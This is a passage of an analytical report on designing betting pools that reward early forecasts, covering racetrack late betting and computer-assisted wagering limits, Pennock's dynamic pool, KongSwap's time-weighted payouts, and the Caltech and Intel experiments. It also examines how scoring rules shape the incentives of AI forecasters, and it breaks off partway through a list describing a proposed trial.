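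The effect is concentrated at the end. When the researchers measured the change over a longer period, the extra return for the same 10% fall shrank:

| Period before the start | Extra return per 100 yen for a 10% fall in odds |
|---|---|
| Last 5 minutes | 3.4 yen |
| Last 10 minutes | 1.6 yen |
| Last 15 minutes | 0.9 yen |
| Last 20 minutes | 0.6 yen |

One would expect this if informed bettors wait to bet and the final odds don't fully reflect what they know. But the odds data don't show who placed the bets, so the link to private information is an inference. Late changes in the odds predicted returns less well in races where an unusually large share of the money arrived in the last five minutes, perhaps because more bettors with poor information had joined in.

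Late bets rarely made a profit either. Hanyu and colleagues compared an imaginary bettor who copied all the bets from the last five minutes with one who copied all the earlier bets. The late bettor made a profit in 5.4% of races and the early bettor in 3.9%. Bettors can't easily exploit the pattern, because the full change in the odds is known only after betting has closed. But an organiser who records when each stake arrives could give late movements extra weight when turning the final odds into a forecast.

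### Computer-assisted betting

North American racing offers the nearest large-scale example of automated forecasters choosing when to bet. Computer-assisted wagering (CAW) teams use programs to send large batches of bets, often in the last moments before a race. Horse Racing Nation's *Horseplayers are warned that computers 'are not going away'* reports that batch betting grew from 8% to 33% of the market in two decades, while total betting halved after adjusting for inflation. The share varies by track. The president of Elite Turf Club, which handles bets for many of the computer teams, told TrueNicks in 2025 that Santa Anita in California considers about 20% appropriate.

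The late bets annoy other customers, who see one set of odds when they bet and are paid at another. Tracks have responded by making the programs bet earlier. The New York Racing Association (NYRA) began in July 2021 with the win pool, where people bet on which horse will finish first. Hegarty (2021), in *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs*, puts the cut-off at three minutes before the start, while later reports put it at two. The teams stopped betting in that pool rather than bet earlier.

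Del Mar and Santa Anita adopted a two-minute cut-off for their win pools in 2025, according to the racing newspaper DRF. On February 5, 2026, NYRA extended its restrictions to nearly all its pools. Accounts can still bet in the last minute, but at no more than six bets per second, which many tracks regard as the most a sophisticated person could manage with generally available tools (DRF, *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions*, 2026).

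*NYRA temporarily suspends CAW restrictions* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that on the first day, one CAW team lost three win bets totalling $206,700, all placed with three minutes to go. NYRA paused the rule the next day to upgrade its betting system, which it said was unrelated to those bets.

The restrictions had a large effect once they were back in force. Computer-assisted betting at NYRA fell by nearly 50%, according to Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*. DRF's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that NYRA's measure of price volatility in its exacta pools, where people bet on the first two finishers in order, dropped from 5.95 in January to 2.59 between mid-February and late May. Halfway through the summer season at Saratoga, computer-assisted betting was down about 29% and ordinary betting was up 6.8%, according to Past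 the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record*.

These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and the January races differed from the spring ones in other ways. Volatility is also the wrong measure for an organiser that wants forecasts. Odds may barely move in the last minute because less information is reaching them. If late money is as informative in New York as it appears to be in Japan, NYRA may have given up some accuracy to keep its customers happy. That is probably a good trade for a racetrack but could be a bad one for a forecasting pool.

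NYRA's rule would also be hard to copy. It protects slow bettors from fast ones, but in a pool of AI systems all the bettors would be fast. A limit of six bets per second per account also wouldn't restrain an operator with a hundred accounts. Racetracks can apply such limits because betting operators know who their customers are. Elite Turf Club's president, for example, told TrueNicks that each of the club's customers is a single person or a company with one owner.

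Participants in racing pools are also quick to suspect favouritism. NYRA owns 20% of Elite and the racetrack company 1/ST Racing owns the other 80%, according to CHRB's *Computer Assisted Wagering*, a letter sent to California's racing regulator in answer to questions from the public. The letter also says that Elite's players receive the same betting data as the public. Seven horseplayers have nevertheless sued, claiming that computer-assisted betting has turned American pools into an illegal gambling operation. In September 2026, the tracks and betting-system companies asked the court to dismiss the case (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit*). An organiser that runs a forecasting pool and also enters its own AI system should expect similar complaints.

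### Pennock's dynamic pool

Racetracks use deadlines to get late bettors to bet earlier. Pennock's dynamic pari-mutuel market, an early attempt at a better design, uses prices instead. Bettors buy shares in an outcome, and those shares become more expensive as people bet on it, so a dollar no longer always buys the same claim on the winnings.

In the simplest version, winners get their own money back and divide the losers' money in proportion to their shares. Let M₁ and M₀ be the money bet for and against the event, and N₁ and N₀ the numbers of shares sold on each side. If the event happens, each winning share earns M₀/N₁ on top of the refund. Pennock sets the current price of a share in the event at M₁/N₀, which is what a share on the other side would earn if the event didn't happen. The price rises continuously during a purchase, so spending m dollars on the event buys

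N₀ × ln(1 + m/M₁)

shares, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The organiser has to start the pool with some money and shares on both sides, because the formula only works with positive numbers. Suppose it puts in $30 and 30 shares on each side. The first forecaster spends $10 on the event and gets 8.63 shares, which raises the price from $1 to $1.33. The second then spends $10 on the event too and gets only 6.69 shares. If nobody else bets and the event happens, the first makes $5.71 and the second $4.43. In an ordinary pool with the same stakes, each would make $6. Splitting a purchase doesn't help, since two accounts that spend $5 one after the other get the same 8.63 shares between them.

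Unlike an ordinary pool, this one can also react to news, because participants can sell their shares before the outcome is known if they find a buyer. A forecaster that bets early can take its profit once others agree with it.

But a forecaster can sometimes make more by betting later, because the price of backing the event falls as people buy shares against it. Suppose that after the first forecaster's purchase, somebody spends $30 against the event. The price of backing it drops from $1.33 to 70 cents, and a latecomer's $10 now buys 12.67 shares. If the event happens, the latecomer makes $14.82 and the first forecaster only $10.09. A forecaster that expects money to arrive on the other side should wait for it, which brings back the guessing about rivals that the design was meant to reduce.

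Forecasters still have to predict the final payout as well, because later bets change how much each share earns. Pennock simplifies the problem by assuming that the current payout per share is the best estimate of the final one. On that assumption, the pool implies a probability of

M₁N₁/(M₁N₁ + M₀N₀)

After the two $10 purchases, this gives 71.6%, although only 62.5% of the money is on the event. Pennock conjectured that the assumption would hold in a reasonably efficient market but couldn't prove it. If the assumption fails, the organiser may publish the wrong probability even when every participant bets sensibly.

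Another version redistributes all the money, including the winners' own stakes. This makes shares easier to resell, because each is worth the same whatever its owner paid. But someone who buys at a high price can back the right outcome and still lose money if many others later buy the same shares cheaply.

None of these versions comes with a proof that forecasters should bet honestly or promptly. Pennock left for future work both tests with real traders and a formal analysis of when traders would act on information.

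## Weighting stakes by time of entry

In Pennock's pool, a share becomes more expensive as money arrives on its side. A simpler way to reward early bets is to weight each stake by when it was placed. In April 2025, KongSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been running ordinary pari-mutuel pools for about a month, proposed giving later stakes a smaller claim on the winnings. It complained that late correct bets diluted the other winners' rewards and that users had no incentive to bet early. It also wanted correct bettors to get at least their stake back, however late they bet.

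### KongSwap's rule

A stake placed at time t, in a pool that stays open for a total time T, gets the weight

α^(t/T)

KongSwap set α at 0.1, so the weight falls from 1 at the opening to 0.1 at the close, halving about every 30% of the way. Winners get their stakes back and divide the losing stakes in proportion to stake times weight:

payout = stake + (stake × weight / C) × losing stakes

where C is the sum of the winners' weighted stakes.

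KongSwap's example is a pool of 450 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Three winners stake 100 each, which leaves 150 in losing stakes for them to divide:

| Time of entry | Weight | Weighted stake | Share of losing stakes | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1.000 | 100.0 | 104.0 | 204.0 |
| Halfway | 0.316 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 132.9 |
| 90% of the way | 0.126 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 113.1 |

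An ordinary pool would have paid each winner 150. Under KongSwap's rule, the first winner makes about eight times as much profit as the third.

The rule can reverse the usual incentive to wait. In an earlier example, a forecaster that gave its side a 70% chance of winning bet $10 in a pool with $30 on each side. It expected to get back $12.25 if it bet at the close, but only $10.50 if it bet early and two rivals followed with $10 each. If the original $60 is bet at the opening and any followers bet halfway through the betting period, then under KongSwap's weights the forecaster expects to get back $11.53 by betting at the opening and $7.68 by waiting until the close.

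KongSwap planned to use the rule only in new markets. In March 2026, it announced that it would close the whole platform. *What We Learned from KongSwap*, a review by another trading project, SSS DeFi, reports that the official reason was weak product-market fit, so the closure is little evidence for or against the rule.

### When a bet is worth making

KongSwap published no analysis of how bettors should respond to its weights, so we derived the results below from its payout formula. Unless we give a stake size, they apply to stakes too small to affect the totals.

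Suppose the pool closes with Y dollars on the event and N dollars against it, and C is the sum of the weighted stakes on the event. A dollar bet on the event at weight w wins wN/C if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief q therefore expects a profit from backing the event if

q/(1 − q) > C/(wN)

Similarly, if D is the sum of the weighted stakes against the event, betting against it is profitable on average when q/(1 − q) is less than wY/D.

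Take a pool that ends with $100 on each side and an average weight of 0.5, so that C and D are both $50:

| Time of entry | Weight | Backing the event pays above a belief of | Betting against it pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1.000 | 33% | 67% |
| Halfway | 0.316 | 61% | 39% |
| 90% of the way | 0.126 | 80% | 20% |
| Close | 0.100 | 83% | 17% |

With a tenth of the period left, only forecasters who put the event's probability above about 80% or below about 20% should bet. If news then raises the probability from 50% to 75%, nobody has a reason to bet on the news, so the odds don't change.

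Even a forecaster that knows nothing should bet at the opening. If it assigns a probability of 50%, it expects to make 50 cents on a dollar staked on either side. If it knew it could be 90% sure by halfway, waiting until then would earn it only 47 cents on average. A forecaster with one dollar to stake therefore does better to bet at the opening without information than to do the research first.

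### Betting on both sides at the opening

An opening bettor can also avoid the risk by staking $1 on each side of the same pool. Whichever side wins, the losing stakes total $101, and the bettor holds 1/51 of the winners' weighted stakes. It gets $1.98 on top of its winning stake and loses the other dollar, for a riskless profit of about 98 cents on $2.

To find the general condition, suppose a bettor stakes y on the event and n against it, both at weight w.

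1. If the event happens, the bettor gains ywN/C and loses n. It makes a profit if n/y is less than wN/C.
2. If the event doesn't happen, the bettor gains nwY/D and loses y. It makes a profit if n/y is greater than D/(wY).
3. Some ratio of stakes satisfies both conditions if D/(wY) is less than wN/C, which rearranges to

w² > (C/Y) × (D/N)

The two factors on the right are the average weights on each side. A small two-sided bet can therefore make a riskless profit if the square of its weight is greater than the product of those averages. An opening stake has a weight of 1, so for any α below 1 it meets this condition whenever there is money on both sides and anyone bets after the opening.

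The bettor still has to guess how the money will divide and how late it will arrive, because both determine the right ratio of stakes. If the average weight is 0.5 on each side, equal opening stakes can't lose money overall as long as neither side ends up with more than twice the other's money. Suppose the pool instead ends with $150 on the event and $50 against it. A bettor that staked a dollar on each side at the opening loses about 33 cents if the event happens and wins about $5 if it doesn't. If it had foreseen the split, it could have staked 81 cents on the event and 19 cents against it, and made about 35 cents either way.

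Equal stakes are safe over a wider range if money arrives later. With an average weight of 0.2, they are safe as long as one side has no more than five times as much money as the other. Bettors in ordinary pools tend to bet late, as in the Japanese races that Hanyu and colleagues studied. They would probably bet earlier under KongSwap's rule, but the more of them still bet late, the more a two-sided opening bet earns.

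Competition among bettors who stake both sides at the opening reduces their profit but fills the pool with uninformed money. In the pool with $100 on each side from other bettors, opening stakes totalling $450 on each side would still earn 5%, or $45 of the $100 that the other winners would have made. The pool would then hold $1,100, but $900 of it would carry no information about the event. If the other bettors had instead put 70% of their money on the event, the two-sided stakes would lower the event's share of the pool from 70% to about 54%.

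The return that bettors demand depends partly on how long the pool ties up their money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes how traders in ordinary markets give up what they could have earned elsewhere, which makes distant questions less attractive and pushes their prices towards 50%. A two-sided bet that earns 5% is almost certainly worthwhile on a question that closes tomorrow, but may not be on one that stays open for a year.

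The organiser could place the first stakes itself, on both sides, which would leave less profit for outsiders. But if it staked $450 on each side, other bettors then staked $150 on the event and $50 against it, and the event happened, the organiser would lose about $21.

A gentler decay reduces the problem. The next table assumes that money arrives at a steady rate and divides equally between the sides.

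| α | Average weight | Riskless return on a small two-sided opening bet | Belief needed to bet at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 78% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 19% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.7% | 51% |

If a stake at the close counts 0.9 times as much as one at the opening, the two-sided bet earns little, and late news can still move the odds. But with so small a reduction, forecasters have little reason to bet early.

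### Large stakes at the close

A low weight doesn't stop a wealthy latecomer from taking much of the winnings. Suppose someone is almost certain that the event will happen and stakes $1,000 on it just before the close, in the pool with $100 on each side. The latecomer's weighted stake is $100, compared with a total of $50 for everyone else on that side, so the latecomer takes two-thirds of the losing stakes, or $66.67. The earlier winners' total profit falls from $100 to $33.33. In an ordinary pool, the latecomer would have taken $90.91.

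KongSwap's refund makes this possible, because a bettor that is sure of the outcome is also sure of getting its stake back. A less certain bettor has to limit its stake. If it is risk-neutral and has enough money, its best stake on the event is

[√(wNC × q/(1 − q)) − C] / w

provided this is positive. At the close, this comes to $171 for a belief of 90% and $1,725 for a belief of 99%. In an ordinary pool of the same size, a bettor at 99% would stake only $895. The low weight makes it stake more, because it needs more money to claim a good share of the winnings.

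The organiser should therefore close the pool before anyone can learn the outcome. Steeper weights are a poor substitute, because they also deter forecasters with useful but inconclusive evidence.

### The effect of fees

KongSwap's formula has no fee, but many pools charge one. Foregate's *Pari-Mutuel Market* describes a 10% fee on the whole payout, including the winner's own stake. Minute Markets' *Rewards and Fees* lists a fee of 4% of the total pool, plus a small fixed charge for each winner.

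The table applies these percentages, and the 20% typical of American racetracks, to every payout in the pool with $100 on each side:

| Fee | Profit from $1 on each side at the opening | Belief needed to bet 90% of the way through | Profit from a correct $1,000 bet at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.98 | 80% | $66.67 |
| 4% | $0.86 | 83% | $24.00 |
| 10% | $0.68 | 89% | −$40.00 |
| 20% | $0.38 | 99.9% | −$146.67 |

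The fee would have to reach about 33% to make the two-sided bet unprofitable. A much lower fee would deter late bettors, because they pay it on their stake too and win little compared with that stake. The fee also breaks KongSwap's promise that correct bettors never lose money.

Charging the fee only on winnings would preserve that promise, but both strategies would remain profitable. With a 10% fee, the two-sided bet would earn 78 cents and the late bet would earn $60.

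### Splitting and collusion

An operator gains nothing by splitting a stake between accounts that back the same side at the same time. Two $50 stakes placed at the opening have the same total weighted stake as one $100 stake, so they earn the same total, and nobody else's payout changes. But banning an account from backing both sides wouldn't stop the two-sided bet, because an operator could open a second account.

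Splitting a one-sided bet over time reduces its winnings. Someone who stakes $50 at the opening and $50 halfway has a weighted stake of $65.80, compared with $100 for someone who stakes the full $100 at the opening. This assumes that the organiser dates each payment separately. If the organiser dated an account's whole balance by the first payment, a bettor could stake a cent at the opening, add the rest at the close and get the full weight on everything.

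A two-sided bettor can place its bets at different times and still make a riskless profit if the product of its two weights exceeds the product of the average weights on the two sides. In the pool with $100 on each side, it can place one bet at the opening and the other up to 60% of the way through. For example, a bettor that stakes $1 against the event at the opening and $1.80 on it halfway through makes about 14 cents if the event happens and 20 cents if it doesn't. Before the second bet, it can see how the early money divided, so it has less to guess.

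Forecasters who would otherwise bet late on opposite sides can profit by colluding. Suppose one puts the probability of an event at 90% and the other at 10%, and each plans to stake $1 when the weight is 0.126. Whichever is right wins about 25 cents, and the other loses $1. Together they lose about 75 cents whatever happens, so they would gain by agreeing to stay out, which is a form of coalition arbitrage. They could also bet privately with each other, and the organiser would then learn neither view.

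A larger group might agree to stake only at the close. All stakes would then have the same weight, and the pool would work like an ordinary pari-mutuel. But the agreement would be hard to maintain. If the others put $100 on each side at the close, a member that broke the agreement and staked $1 on each side at the opening would make $8.18 whatever the outcome.

### Rising ticket prices

*Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues, 2007) describes a mechanism that penalises late bets by raising the price of a ticket over time. In the experiments, students received private clues about which of six outcomes was true and had two minutes to buy tickets. The price rose by one franc a second, from 90 to 210 francs of experimental money. The holders of winning tickets shared all the ticket revenue, plus a bonus from the experimenters.

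Axelrod and colleagues describe the rising ticket price as, in a sense, a tax on waiting. A franc spent at the close buys 43% as many tickets as one spent at the opening, so the penalty for waiting is much milder than KongSwap's.

Another difference is that winners don't get their stakes back before the division. If KongSwap's three winners had bought tickets at these prices, without a bonus, they would have received 219.0, 131.4 and 99.6, so the last would have lost money despite being right. With KongSwap's steeper weights and no refund, the last winner would have received 39.3, so weights that steep need a refund if anyone is to bet late.

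Sharing all the revenue makes the forecast easier to read. At any moment, the ticket price affects the return on every outcome equally, so it doesn't affect which outcome offers the best return. With two outcomes, a bettor should prefer the event if q/(1 − q) is greater than the ratio of tickets on the event to tickets against it at the close. Axelrod and colleagues therefore use each outcome's share of the tickets as its estimated probability. Under KongSwap's rule, the weight applies to the winnings but not to the refunded stake, so the better side can depend on the time of entry.

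Rising ticket prices don't prevent riskless profit. An early buyer can cover every outcome in proportion to the final ticket sales, and profits if its price is low enough compared with what others pay. If money arrives at a steady rate over the two minutes, a small buyer at the opening earns about 57% this way, even before the bonus. As with KongSwap's rule, the buyer has to guess the final proportions.

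Pennock's dynamic pool rewards uninformed early bettors less because its prices depend on the money staked, not on the time. The version with refunds works like KongSwap's rule with 1/price as the weight. In the earlier example, the organiser starts the pool with $30 and 30 shares on each side. If someone then spends $10 on the event and $10 against it, in that order, and nobody else bets, they lose $1.06 if the event happens and gain 81 cents if it doesn't. For the version without refunds, Pennock finds that a dollar on each side has an expected profit of zero, under the same assumption about final payouts as before.

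### What an early bet reveals

In a time-weighted pool, the bets with the highest weights may be the least informative. In the pool with $100 on each side, an opening bet on the event is profitable on average for anyone who thinks its probability is above 33%. A bettor who chooses the more profitable side must give that side at least a 50% chance, but a bettor with no information can choose either. A late bet at a weight of 0.126 implies that the bettor gives the chosen side more than about an 80% chance, if they judged the final pools correctly. An organiser that wants a forecast therefore shouldn't use the payout weights to decide how much each bet counts as evidence.

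An opening bettor's choice of side also depends on how it expects others to bet. If it expects the pool to end with $150 on the event and $50 against it, with an average weight of 0.5 on each side, it should prefer the event only if its belief is above 81%. A forecaster with a belief of 70% would therefore open by betting against an event it thinks is likely.

Early bettors may also misrepresent what they know. Lin and Chen's *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets* studies two traders who each receive a private signal and buy shares one after the other in a pool similar to Pennock's. If the pool starts at 50%, there is an equilibrium in which the first trader bets honestly or stays out. When the second trader knows the outcome, the first stays out unless its signal is right more than about 71% of the time. Traders may therefore have evidence even when nobody bets early.

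For some other starting probabilities, the first trader does better by buying fewer shares than its evidence justifies. This misleads the second trader and raises the payout per share. The incentive is stronger if the first trader can bet again at the end. In an example from Lin and Chen, the first trader's signal is right 60% of the time and the second's 80%, and the first trader gains by pretending to have received the opposite signal.

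Lin and Chen didn't study time-based weights, but in KongSwap's pool too, an early bettor's winnings depend on later bets. In the pool with $100 on each side, a small opening bet on the event wins $2.00 per dollar if the event happens. If later bettors add $10 on the same side at a weight of 0.126, the opening bet wins $1.95 per dollar. If the early bettor misleads them into betting that $10 against the event, it wins $2.20. Because the weights reduce how much followers cut into its winnings, an early bettor has less reason to hide its view, but it still gains from persuading others to take the wrong side.

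## Results from pools that reward early entry

Few organisers have published results from pools that reward early stakes. The most detailed come from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Axelrod and colleagues ran their pools with rising ticket prices. Intel later used a related mechanism to forecast its sales.

### The Caltech pools

Axelrod and colleagues set out to improve the design in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (2003), in which Plott, Wit and Yang sold tickets at a constant price and stopped the betting at a random moment. The final odds reflected some of what participants knew, but bluffing and waiting limited how much. In the harder of the two settings they tried, the models that fitted best assumed that people bet using only their own information.

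Axelrod and colleagues used the harder setting. Every participant got three clues a round. Each clue had a one in three chance of being the right outcome, and was otherwise one of the five wrong ones, chosen at random. A participant whose clues all matched should have given that outcome a 76% chance. One with two matching clues should have given the matching outcome 49%, and one with three different clues should have given each of those outcomes 24%. About 4% of participants had three matching clues.

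Betting closed at a fixed time. In some rounds, the experimenters then showed everyone the final odds without revealing the winner, and let them bet again with the same clues for a separate pot.

About 80 students took part in seven sessions of 9 to 19 people each. The analysis covers 132 rounds, made up of 48 single rounds and 42 repeated pairs. In the last four sessions, each participant could spend the equivalent of $2.50 a round, of which $1.50 was a loan, and the experimenters added $5 to the pot. The amounts were twice as large in the first three.

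The rising price should have made it unprofitable to wait and copy. Suppose ten participants spent all their money at a steady rate over the two minutes, as the price rose steadily from 90 to 210 francs. They would have paid an average of 142 francs per ticket, and with the experimenters' bonus the pot would have held 170 francs for every ticket sold. Someone who copied everyone else's proportions at the last moment would have got back 170 francs for every 210 spent, a loss of 19% whichever outcome won. Copying would have been profitable only in the first 80 seconds, while tickets were below 170 francs.

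### Accuracy

In the single rounds, the outcome with the most tickets won 71% of the time, and one of the top two won 92% of the time. The pools predicted much better than a typical participant could have alone. The favourite outcome of participants with two matching clues won only 51% of the time. For those with three matching clues, the figure was about 90%, but there were too few of them for the difference from the pool to be statistically significant.

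The clues contained much more information than the odds revealed. Somebody who counted all the clues would have picked the winner 98% of the time. Because the clues were independent, an organiser could have recovered all this information from honest probability reports. A sealed weighted-score pool might therefore have done better than the pari-mutuel, but the experiment didn't include one.

It is also unclear how much the rising price helped. Both the single and the repeated rounds picked winners more often than the earlier constant-price pools, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. When participants bet a second time, the winner was more likely to be among the three most popular outcomes. The rising price alone had no significant effect on how often the winner ranked highly.

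This could easily be because the experiment was small. An experimenter needs about 360 rounds under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% in how often the favourite wins.

Axelrod and colleagues report that the favourite attracted a significantly larger share of the tickets when prices rose. They put the significance level at 1%, but their t-statistic of 2.10 corresponds to about 4%. They also had to estimate the uncertainty in the older results from their own data. A larger share for the favourite makes the forecast more confident, which is an improvement only if the favourite wins often enough to justify it.

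Besides the price, these pools also differed from the earlier ones in that the closing time was fixed instead of random and the students were different. Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the cost of delay made the pools aggregate information faster, but they don't report purchase times, so their results don't show whether people bet earlier.

### Overpriced long shots

One explanation for the favourite–longshot bias seen at racetracks is that people overestimate small probabilities. Axelrod and colleagues favoured another explanation, that participants can't take back a bet that seemed sensible when they placed it but may look foolish once others have bet. On this view, the final odds still contain mistakes from before the betting settled down.

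The repeated rounds made it possible to test this, because participants began the second round already knowing the first round's odds. The table compares each outcome's share of the tickets with how often it won. The first-time rounds include the single rounds and the first round of each pair.

| Popularity of outcome | First-time rounds: share of tickets | First-time rounds: wins | Second rounds: share of tickets | Second rounds: wins |
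|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| 2nd | 17.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| 3rd | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 4th to 6th together | 10.4% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |

The rising price alone didn't remove the bias. In the 90 first-time rounds, participants bought enough tickets on the three least popular outcomes to imply about nine wins, but those outcomes won only three times. When participants bet again, they bought far fewer of these tickets, and the remaining differences between odds and results weren't statistically significant.

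Axelrod and colleagues conclude that repetition removed the bias and that psychology didn't cause it. But 42 rounds are too few to show that the bias disappeared entirely. The three least popular outcomes still had 6% of the tickets, which implies two or three wins, but they never won. If the odds had been right, this would have happened about 7% of the time. Repetition clearly reduced the money bet on long shots, but some overpricing may have remained.

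The rising price may even have contributed to the bias. In the ten-person example, someone who covers every outcome at the opening makes a riskless profit, which the bonus raises to 89%. A bettor who tried this in a first-time round, without knowing how sales would divide, would probably have bought too many tickets on outcomes that later became unpopular. In a second round, the first round's odds would have been a good guide to how sales would divide. Axelrod and colleagues don't report whether anyone bet this way.

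Repeating a pool also gives participants a reason to bluff in the first round, as Dana did in the earlier example with two sealed rounds. The favourite won about 65% of first rounds in pairs, compared with 71% of single rounds. Axelrod and colleagues attribute the gap to unluckier clues in the paired rounds. The gap is small enough to be chance, and bluffing could also have caused it.

### The field test at Intel

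People who supply information for a large company's sales forecasts may have reasons to distort it. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), by Gillen, Plott and Shum, describes a long-running test at Intel of a mechanism developed from laboratory work. The mechanism turned participants' bets into a probability distribution for future sales and gave them an incentive to reveal information promptly.

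The forecasts were most accurate at short horizons and for direct sales channels. According to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), an earlier version of the study, the forecasts beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time.

Beating the official forecast 59% of the time is encouraging, because that forecast was a strong benchmark. But distinguishing this win rate from chance at the usual 5% level would take about 120 independent comparisons, and forecasts of the same product's sales in successive months are unlikely to be independent. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a method could win 59% of the time and still have a larger average error if it won by small margins and lost by large ones.

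Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*, a blog post about prediction markets, quotes a 2007 article by Jay Hopman of Intel. Hopman describes about 18 months of pilot forecasts, developed with unnamed academic partners, probably in the same programme. The pilots' errors ranged from about the same as the official forecasts' to 20% smaller. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts were within 2.7% of actual sales.

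The official forecasts were off by only a few percent, so the possible gain was small. For example, a 20% reduction would bring a 3% error down to 2.4%. That could still be worth a lot to a company deciding how many chips to make.

Hopman also notes that the two sets of forecasts weren't independent. If participants knew the official forecast, they could use it as a starting point, so a fair test would measure how much accuracy they added. If the official forecasters watched the bets, they could have copied any improvement, making the pool look less useful than it was. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in response to the post, and also asked how many markets Intel had run and whether it had used final or average prices.

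Neither comparison shows what rewarding early entry contributed. Intel's mechanism also differed from its ordinary forecasting by offering anonymity, paying for accuracy and combining many people's opinions. Hopman credits these features for the results, along with feedback that helped participants learn from past forecasts. A fair test would compare two pools at Intel that differed only in how much they rewarded early entry.

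Intel never published the names of participants or winners, but according to Hopman, everyone knew who they were. Employees may therefore have cared about their reputations as well as the prizes. An AI forecaster's operator might not have the same motives.

### KongSwap after the change

No one appears to have published an analysis of volume, entry times, early bettors' winnings or accuracy under KongSwap's time-weighted rule. When KongSwap proposed the rule, it gave no figures for how late people had been betting or how accurate the odds had been, and its only numerical example was hypothetical.

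The proposal therefore shows that one operator considered late betting a problem, but it is not evidence that the weights solved it. New data are unlikely because KongSwap has announced that it is closing.

Old betting records, if somebody obtained them, might show whether the same accounts placed opening stakes on both sides, which would suggest that they were after the riskless profit described earlier. It would be more interesting to learn whether accounts that backed only one side at the opening were right more often than the odds at the time implied. If they were, the rule was bringing in information early as well as money.

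Comparing accuracy before and after the change would give much weaker evidence. Only new markets were due to use the weights, so the two groups would cover different questions at different times. The old pools also came from the platform's first weeks, when users were still learning how it worked. Early betting could have increased in later pools just because regular users had become familiar with the site.

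### Time-weighted scores for AI forecasters

Some organisers reward early forecasts without using a pool. In one network of AI forecasters, each system can update its forecasts until a cut-off. The network divides the time a question is open into intervals, currently four hours long, and compares each forecast with the others made in the same interval. It uses the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

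The network then takes a weighted average over all the intervals. If a question has n intervals, the weight of the interval that begins after j of them have passed is

e^(1 − n/(n − j))

The weight falls from 1 in the first interval to 0.37 halfway through the period and 0.05 three-quarters of the way through. On a question that stays open for ten days, the first five days account for about 87% of the total weight and the last two and a half for less than 1%. An advantage over rivals is therefore worth more than 80 times as much in the first quarter of the period as in the last.

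The network's weights fall even faster than KongSwap's towards the end, but uninformed forecasters earn no reward just for being early. A forecaster that makes the same forecast as its rivals scores zero, however early it is. Because the weights are fixed in advance and multiply a proper score, forecasters also still get their highest expected score in each interval by reporting honestly. The main drawback is that forecasters have almost no reason to keep searching for news near the end.

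The network's designers chose these weights because they believe forecasting gets exponentially harder the further away the event is. But difficulty alone doesn't justify such steep weights, since each forecast competes only with others made at the same time. A better reason would be that early answers are more valuable to the people who use the forecasts.

Other parts of the scheme weaken the incentive to be honest. The network adds up each miner's scores over a recent run of questions, sets negative totals to zero and squares the rest. It then weights miners in proportion to these squared totals, so a big success can raise a miner's weight a lot, but a big failure can't take it below zero.

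Suppose a forecaster has a total of zero with one question left, and everyone, including the forecaster, believes the probability is 50%. An honest report leaves its total at zero. If it reports 90% throughout and the event happens, its total rises to about 0.59, which gives 0.35 after squaring. If the event doesn't happen, its total is negative and it gets zero, the same as for an honest report. So it has a reason to exaggerate even though it knows nothing the others don't. A forecaster with a large positive total has less reason to gamble, because it has more to lose.

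The rules also score missing forecasts more leniently for new miners. An existing miner that doesn't forecast a question gets the worst possible score, while a new one gets zero for any question that opened before it joined. An operator with a bad record may therefore do better by opening a new account, unless joining costs more than the fresh start is worth.

This is a scoring scheme, because participants compete for weight in the network and no stakes pass from losers to winners. Even strong results from it would therefore provide little evidence about whether a time-weighted pool works. No published comparison seems to show whether its early weights improved the network's forecasts.

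### Accurate odds and honest forecasters

A pool can produce accurate odds even if nobody in it reports honestly. Suppose ten forecasters all correctly believe that an event has a 70% chance, but half of them report 90% and the other half 50%. Their reports average 70%, so the organiser would get an accurate forecast from the pool but be misled by each individual report.

The Caltech experiments could have measured honesty, because the experimenters knew every participant's clues and could calculate what each should have believed. If someone with three matching clues had backed a different outcome at similar odds, that purchase would have been a bluff. Axelrod and colleagues report only the pools' combined results, so it isn't clear whether the rising price reduced bluffing.

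Their experiments also leave out the main difficulty with time weights, because participants received all their clues before the betting opened. By betting early, they gave up only what they might have learned from others' bets. In a pool that lasts for weeks, some of the best evidence arrives late, and steep weights can make betting on that evidence unprofitable. A rising price could therefore work well in a two-minute experiment but badly on a question about next month's election.

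The participants were also people with a single account and little money at stake. A student playing for a dollar or two probably won't work out how to cover every outcome in the right proportions. A company that runs AI forecasters could write a program to do this in every pool and hide the bets behind several accounts. The Caltech results may therefore overstate how well rewards for early entry would work in a pool of AI systems.

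### A trial that would settle the question

A better experiment would run each question in three pools that had the same fee, subsidy, refund rule and closing time, and differed only in their time weights. The first pool would give every stake the same weight. In the second, the weight would fall gradually to 0.5 by the close, and in the third to 0.1. A sealed weighted-score pool could run alongside them to test whether an organiser that wants honest forecasts needs an open pool.

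This is much easier with AI forecasters than with people, because the experimenter can enter copies of the same systems in every pool and prevent them from sharing memory or messages. A person who has seen a question in one pool can't forget it before entering the next.

The first stage could use artificial clues like those at Caltech, with some dealt at the opening and the rest at random times while the pool is open. The experimenter would then know what each forecaster ought to believe at every moment, and could measure:

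- how long forecasters wait to bet after receiving a clue;
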